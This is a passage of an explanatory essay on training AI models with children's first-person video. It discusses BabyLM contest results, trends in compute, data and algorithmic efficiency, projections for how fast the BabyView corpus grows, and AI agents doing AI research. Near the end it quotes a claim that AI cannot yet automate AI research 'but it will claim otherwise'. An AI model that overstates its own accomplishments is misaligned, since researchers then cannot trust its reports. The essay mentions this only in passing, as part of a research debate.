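For 2026, Choshen and colleagues folded the multimodal and interaction tracks into the text tracks. The two tracks had received too few entries, no multimodal entry had beaten the baselines, and no interaction entry had outperformed the Strict entries. Entrants may still use images and teachers within the word limits. In the new multilingual track, each team divides 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese.

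### How far this applies to child-view video

BabyLM shows that a better recipe can improve a model more than ten times as much data would, which makes it plausible that the same could happen with video. But BabyLM addresses a different problem. In text, a model can always check its prediction against the next word, so it can learn something about language from every sentence. In BabyView, most utterances don't refer to anything in view. The winning BabyLM methods didn't need a way to identify useful training examples or recognise a cup in a cluttered kitchen.

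The contest doesn't test that ability either. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the official tasks for the 2026 English tracks cover grammar, world knowledge, tracking objects in a story, reading times and the ages at which children learn words. These tasks are all in text, so an entry trained on images gets no credit for knowing what a cup looks like. Earlier multimodal rounds did include DevBench.

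Even within language, the tests leave out much of what children can do. Askari and colleagues, who won another of the 2025 awards, tested whether models notice when someone breaks an unwritten rule of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

Some of the gains could carry over to the EgoBabyVLM contest. A GPT-BERT trained on the transcripts might help with the sentence tasks. It would probably help less with nouns, since changing the language encoder made no consistent difference to naming in Vong and Lake's experiments. The model would also train on about a ninth as much text as BabyLM's smallest track provides.

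Lin and colleagues expect progress to come from new objectives, architectures or curricula. In BabyLM, the earlier contest, entries that changed the objective or the architecture have won repeatedly. Curricula, which present the material in a planned order such as from easy to hard, have been among the most popular ideas. In the first round, 13 of the 31 teams tried one, but most of them got no consistent improvement.

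## Trends in computing, data and algorithms

The BabyLM contests hold the number of training words fixed, but elsewhere chips are getting faster, families are recording more video and researchers are finding better methods, all at the same time. Some of the shortfall in child-view models might therefore disappear without any new idea about how children learn. How much depends on which resources are growing and which ones the models are short of.

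### Computing power

Computing power is growing fastest. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The group's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of four to five times a year from 2010 to May 2024.

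Most of this growth comes from spending. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips improves by only about 49% a year, so the cost of the largest training runs rises about 3.5-fold a year. A university laboratory with a fixed budget gains only the 49% a year and would wait nearly six years for ten times the computing power.

Child-view research uses very little of the computing available. Frank and colleagues trained their middle-sized child-view encoder, which has 86 million weights, for about ten passes over 9.7 million frames. At six operations per weight for each image patch, and some 200 patches per frame, that comes to about 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The training method processes several crops of every frame, so the real figure is probably several times higher. Even 10<sup>20</sup> would be a five-millionth of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4. A well-funded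 company could now train much larger encoders on the same frames for much longer to find out whether a shortage of computing explains part of the weakness of child-view encoders.

### The supply of text and images

The supply of text is growing far more slowly. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to have trained on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A commentator introducing Beren's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* gives a narrower range, 2028 to 2031.

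Kim and colleagues asked how good a language model could get with unlimited computation, starting from the observation that computation is growing faster than the supply of text. They put the growth of web text at about 3% a year. If computation grows fivefold each year, a developer who follows the usual advice to increase model size and training text by the same factor needs about 2.2 times as much text every year.

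Images are more plentiful. An earlier version of the Villalobos study, from 2022, estimated the stock at roughly 8 to 23 trillion and projected that it would run out between 2030 and 2060. The 1.7 billion images used to train the off-the-shelf encoders are about one five-thousandth of the lower estimate.

Child-view video is scarce because almost nobody records children's experiences, though children have new ones every day. The newest BabyView release adds up to about eight months of one child's waking life. Developers could run out of fresh web text while the supply of child-view footage is still growing quickly, so forecasts for one are of little use in predicting the other.

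### Estimating an efficiency doubling time

Better algorithms are harder to count than chips or hours of video. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred their effect from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, which they compared on a few standard collections of text. They began with a formula in which one part of a model's loss shrinks as the number of weights *N* grows, and another part shrinks as the amount of training text *D* grows. Then they let both parts shrink a little every year even if *N* and *D* stay the same:

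$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here *Y* is the year of publication and *Y*<sub>0</sub> a reference year. Fitting the formula to the models gives *a* and *b*, the yearly rates of improvement. To turn *b* into a doubling time, one asks how long it takes for progress to help as much as twice the text would:

$$T_D = \frac{\beta \ln 2}{b}$$

Suppose β is 0.1. Doubling the text then cuts the second part of the loss by 6.7%. If newer methods cut it by about 3.4% a year on the same amount of text, two years of progress are worth one doubling, so *T<sub>D</sub>* is two years. The doubling time for weights, *T<sub>N</sub>*, works the same way. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two rates of progress add up:

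$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient, although the researchers point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain that large.

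The interval is wide partly because newer models were also bigger and were trained on more text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them nearly tenfold.

### Less computing, as much data

A doubling time for computation doesn't show whether a method needs less data. Every row of this table describes the same progress in computation, a halving every eight months.

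| Weights needed halve every | Data needed halve every | Data needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| **8 months** | never | the same |
| **12 months** | 24 months | a quarter |
| **16 months** | 16 months | an eighth |
| **24 months** | 12 months | a sixteenth |

Someone who has 2,701 hours of video and wants 12,000 would get no help from the trend in the first row, but the trend in the last row would make up the difference in just over two years.

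Published estimates disagree about which row is closest to the truth. For image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the computation needed halved every nine months. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, most of that progress came from using computation, rather than data, more efficiently. For text, Ho and colleagues' own results show a larger gain from data efficiency. Of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, they attribute 17% to using data more efficiently, 2% to using weights more efficiently, and the rest to larger models and more text. If both findings hold, past progress has improved data efficiency least in vision, where child-view models most need it.

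Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't tell whether a model improved because its algorithm learns more from the same text or because its developer found better text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tried to separate the two by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They varied the model recipe from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a much newer open model. They also varied the training text, from a 2019 collection of pages linked on Reddit to recent collections that use a classifier to predict which text will improve a model. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Beren likewise calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for whatever progress remains after subtracting the effect of computation.

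This is only partly encouraging for child-view models. Filtering BabyView down to its matched pairs helped in much the same way, and each matched pair was worth about ten average ones. But web developers can replace the pages they discard by fetching more, while a BabyView researcher who discards nine pairs in ten is left with a tenth of a small corpus.

Falling prices are even weaker evidence that models need less data. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These are the costs of running a finished model, and a company can lower them by training a smaller model on more text, so the price can fall while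 the amount of data rises. Competition also affects prices. Roodman and Bye think companies may charge a premium while a level of performance is new.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress: a halving of the required computation every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is based on falling prices after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The three agree closely, but they all concern computation or price, so their agreement doesn't show that models are learning more from each hour of experience.

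### Gains that appear only at large scale

Child-view models are also small, and much of the measured progress seems to benefit large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by replacing a modern language model's components with older equivalents and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most replacements increased the computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate increases gave 21.7, but making all the replacements together gave only 7.9, because the improvements overlap. Even after the researchers added rough estimates from other work for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

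The researchers found much of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, across a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extended both curves to about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, and allowed for a change in how developers divide computation between weights and text. This brought the total gain to about 3,360-fold, 88% of which (on a logarithmic scale) came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

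Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of better algorithms might yield only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they allow for a decade of better chips. A small model that learns words is therefore unlikely to have benefited from anything close to 22,000-fold progress.

The exact numbers are unreliable, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights and the extrapolation covers several powers of ten. Larger networks in the study also trained on more fresh text, so the results can't show what a large network would gain from a corpus of fixed size.

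These trends also do not show that small learners are hard to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. In that case, developers may simply have given less attention to methods for small amounts of data.

Gundlach and colleagues also show how much a measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger language models with one particular improvement gets 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so it makes no progress by that baseline. Researchers who report gains on child-view video should therefore compare new methods with the best recent one, not only with the 2024 model of Sam's recordings.

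### Direct measurements of data efficiency

A few researchers have measured data efficiency itself. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), Dorner studied programs that learn by trial and error to play video games and control simulated robots. The amount of experience they needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. That is fast, but these programs can act and receive rewards, which a program learning from a recording cannot do.

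For text, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues asked in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) how much it helps to reuse the same data. They trained about 400 models and fitted the results with a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

$$D_{\text{fresh}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

Here *U* is the amount of distinct text, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and the estimate of *R*\* is about 15.4. Each further pass adds less than the one before.

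| Passes over the same text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 times |
| **4** | 3.7 times |
| **10** | 7.8 times |
| **40** | 15.2 times |
| **400** | 16.4 times |

When a language model trains repeatedly on the same text, the first few repeats are nearly as good as new text, but after about 40, further repeats add almost nothing. If the same pattern held for child-view video, 400 passes over Sam's 61 hours would help about as much as 1,000 hours of footage seen once. Nobody has tested this, and noisy pairs of frames and words might well behave differently from text.

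Changing the training recipe can push the limit further. Kim and colleagues combined stronger regularisation with averaging several networks, which had the same effect as using up to 5.17 times as much data. A single network an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, retained 83% of the benefit of averaging. In a separate test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and their methods had the same effect as using 17.5 times as much data. That model had already learned from a great deal of other text, so the larger figure is a poor guide to learning from scratch.

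Patel doubts that such results make much difference in practice. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he writes that it isn't clear training has become much more sample-efficient over the last few years, and that developers seem instead to have broadened and improved the training data. The controlled experiments are consistent with his view, since they show what is possible when someone with little data uses a lot of computation. The leading companies have had little reason to do this while fresh text lasted, but child-view researchers are already short of data.

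### When the amount of footage could stop being an excuse

The BabyView corpus grew from 493 hours in its first version to 2,701 in about two years. That is 5.5-fold growth, or about 2.3-fold a year, nearly as fast as the growth in new AI computing capacity. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts that growth at 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how long further growth of the corpus would take from the 2026 release. The first projection assumes that the corpus keeps multiplying at the same rate, and the second assumes that it keeps gaining an average of 1,104 hours a year.

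| Target | Hours | Years, if growth is 2.3-fold | Years, if growth is 1,104 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eighteen months of waking life** | 6,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| **Three years of waking life** | 12,000 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| **Orhan's projection for human-level object recognition** | 20,000 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
| **ImageNet trend line of Long and colleagues** | 10 million | 9.7 | about 9,000 |

The recordings would reach 12,000 hours, or three years of waking life, between 2028 and about 2035. The later date assumes steady growth and is probably too late, since each new version has added more hours than the last (375, 560 and then 1,273). The earlier date assumes the total keeps multiplying and is probably too early. At the present average of 53 hours per child, 12,000 hours would require about 227 children. Otherwise, the current 51 children would have to average 235 hours each, more than the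 most-recorded child has reached so far. The project's goal is 4,000 hours, and going far beyond that would presumably require new funding. If that funding comes, around 2030 seems a reasonable guess for reaching 12,000.

The estimate assumes that footage from many children can stand in for footage from one. Frank and colleagues' comparison of one child with several supports this, but only for encoders that had already been trained on internet data. The estimate also assumes that the recorded hours are typical. If the true average is 350 utterances an hour instead of 697, a three-year-old has heard about 4.2 million utterances. About 6,000 hours of BabyView footage would contain that many, which could bring the date forward to 2027 or 2029.

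A better method would also bring it forward. Three years of experience amounts to 12,000 hours, 4.4 times the present corpus, so a method with an effective data multiplier of 4.4 over today's would do as well on the present corpus as today's method would on all 12,000 hours. Kim and colleagues exceeded that multiplier on text, but no one has done so on child-view video.

When models are compared with younger children, a shortage of data can hardly explain poor performance any more. The corpus's 2,701 hours match the waking time of a child about eight months old. Infants at that age are only beginning to link words to things, so child-view models that know a handful of words are not obviously behind. They would fall far behind if the corpus reached 6,000 hours and their scores still rose as slowly as they do now, because toddlers who have been awake that long understand hundreds of words.

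The last row of the table is about vision. If the ImageNet trend that Long and colleagues measured is even roughly right, no plausible amount of recording will make their kind of encoder see as well as a person, and better vision from children's footage will have to come from another method.

### Wearable cameras and robots

More cameras would help only if researchers could share the recordings. Long and colleagues note that most earlier head-camera studies did not obtain consent for broad sharing, which leaves several major collections closed to other groups. Small cameras that a toddler tolerates all day might multiply the hours recorded, but parents would still have to agree to let strangers watch their family at home.

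Fixed cameras have already recorded close to the amount needed. The Princeton recordings of Raviv and colleagues cover 12 to 14 hours a day over most of a child's first 1,000 days, and could approach 10,000 hours for a single child, including naps. The team's word-learning models used only the speech, and fixed cameras miss the child's own view. Still, researchers could use the recordings to test whether a complete record of one child's speech matters more than a good view.

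Smart glasses on adults could supply far more first-person video than any study of children. Ego4D collected 3,670 hours from 931 people, while the wearers of a popular model could together record that much in an afternoon. Such video may be nearly as useful as a child's for training a vision encoder, since encoders trained on Ego4D have done about as well as those trained on SAYCam. Glasses that track a parent's eyes while the child wears a head camera might be even more useful, because they would record what the parent was looking at when naming something.

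A robot could add the touch, the actions and the choice of where to look that recordings lack. Three robots running 12 hours a day would gather more than 13,000 hours in a year. People would have to talk to them as parents talk to a child, and paying those people would cost far more than the electricity. If the robots were clumsy, much of their video would show the floor. The experiment would be most informative if researchers trained one model on the robot's own experience and another on a recording of it without the actions, to measure how much acting helps a model learn.

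### Forecasts on both sides

Researchers who expect scale to suffice can point to a long record of progress from scaling. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI calls scaling computation "the key to AI progress", while allowing that algorithms and data also matter. Orhan's projection for object recognition is the nearest equivalent for child-view video. But a forecast about the AI industry doesn't apply directly to child-view models, because companies can combine more computation with more data of many kinds, which isn't possible for these models.

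Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects new ideas to matter more. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and 2026 as the start of another age of research. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik hold a similar view and argue for systems that learn by both observing and acting.

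Patel's position is harder to classify. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that companies are adding skills to their models one at a time, such as using a web browser, and argues that this effort would be pointless if a human-like learner were close. He calls himself moderately pessimistic about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term.

People making these forecasts can easily end up arguing about different questions, because a model could match people at most work by learning from enormous amounts of data without ever learning as a child does. Scale would then be enough for the industry, but the question about children would remain open. The two sides make different predictions about child-view models. If scale is enough, the scores of current methods should rise steadily as BabyView grows from 2,701 hours towards 12,000. If new principles are needed,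 those scores should level off, and someone should find a method that does better on the existing footage.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems may speed up the search for a method that learns language from a child's-eye view. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. Frank and colleagues have already used Anthropic's coding agent to help develop, train and check their word-learning models.

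How far this goes towards automating research is in dispute. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, "but it will claim otherwise". In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that a recent acceleration in Anthropic's models shows AI speeding up AI research. OpenAI's models had a similar one-off acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were still weak, and nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale training in reasoning, which the two companies adopted at different times.

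Even imperfect AI agents should help more with algorithms than with collecting footage. Once an encoder has processed the frames, a small word learner takes little compute to train, and the contest supplies fixed data and an automatic score. An agent could try hundreds of variants without asking anyone's permission. Recording a toddler can't be sped up, and BabyView families have six months to withdraw a video before other researchers can use it. *AI in 2030* predicts the same imbalance across science, with physical research advancing less than digital research by the end of the decade.

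AI can still help researchers get more out of existing data. Automatic transcription gave them about seven times as many utterances from SAYCam without new filming, and better software could correct transcripts, separate speakers or follow a parent's gaze.

Some good algorithms may be invisible at the present scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with two simple models of AI capability *C*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the amount of training computation:

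$$C = A\,T \qquad\text{or}\qquad C = \min(A,T)\,T$$

In the first, better algorithms always help. In the second, they help only until *A* reaches *T*, and automated researchers then have to wait for more computation. *T* could also stand for hours of footage. A method that needs 5,000 hours before it overtakes its rivals would look useless in a contest that provides only 863 hours.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks growth in computation only slightly inflates AI companies' estimates of their progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he reasons that companies probably measure progress every few months, so computation grows little between measurements. His argument is weaker for child-view research, where the corpus has grown more than fivefold in two years. Forethought's *Data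 bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow but not stop an AI-driven acceleration in research.

A large automated search would also produce false discoveries. The contest's best baseline has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs. If an agent tried 1,000 changes that did nothing, the best of them would score nearly five points above the average by luck, almost twice BabyMind's gain on Sam's recordings. Rerunning the winners would expose most of these flukes, but an agent that kept adjusting its method to the same 3,700 public test trials could still end up with a method that worked only on those trials. Testing on new words, pictures and recordings would reveal this, but people would still have to collect some of them.
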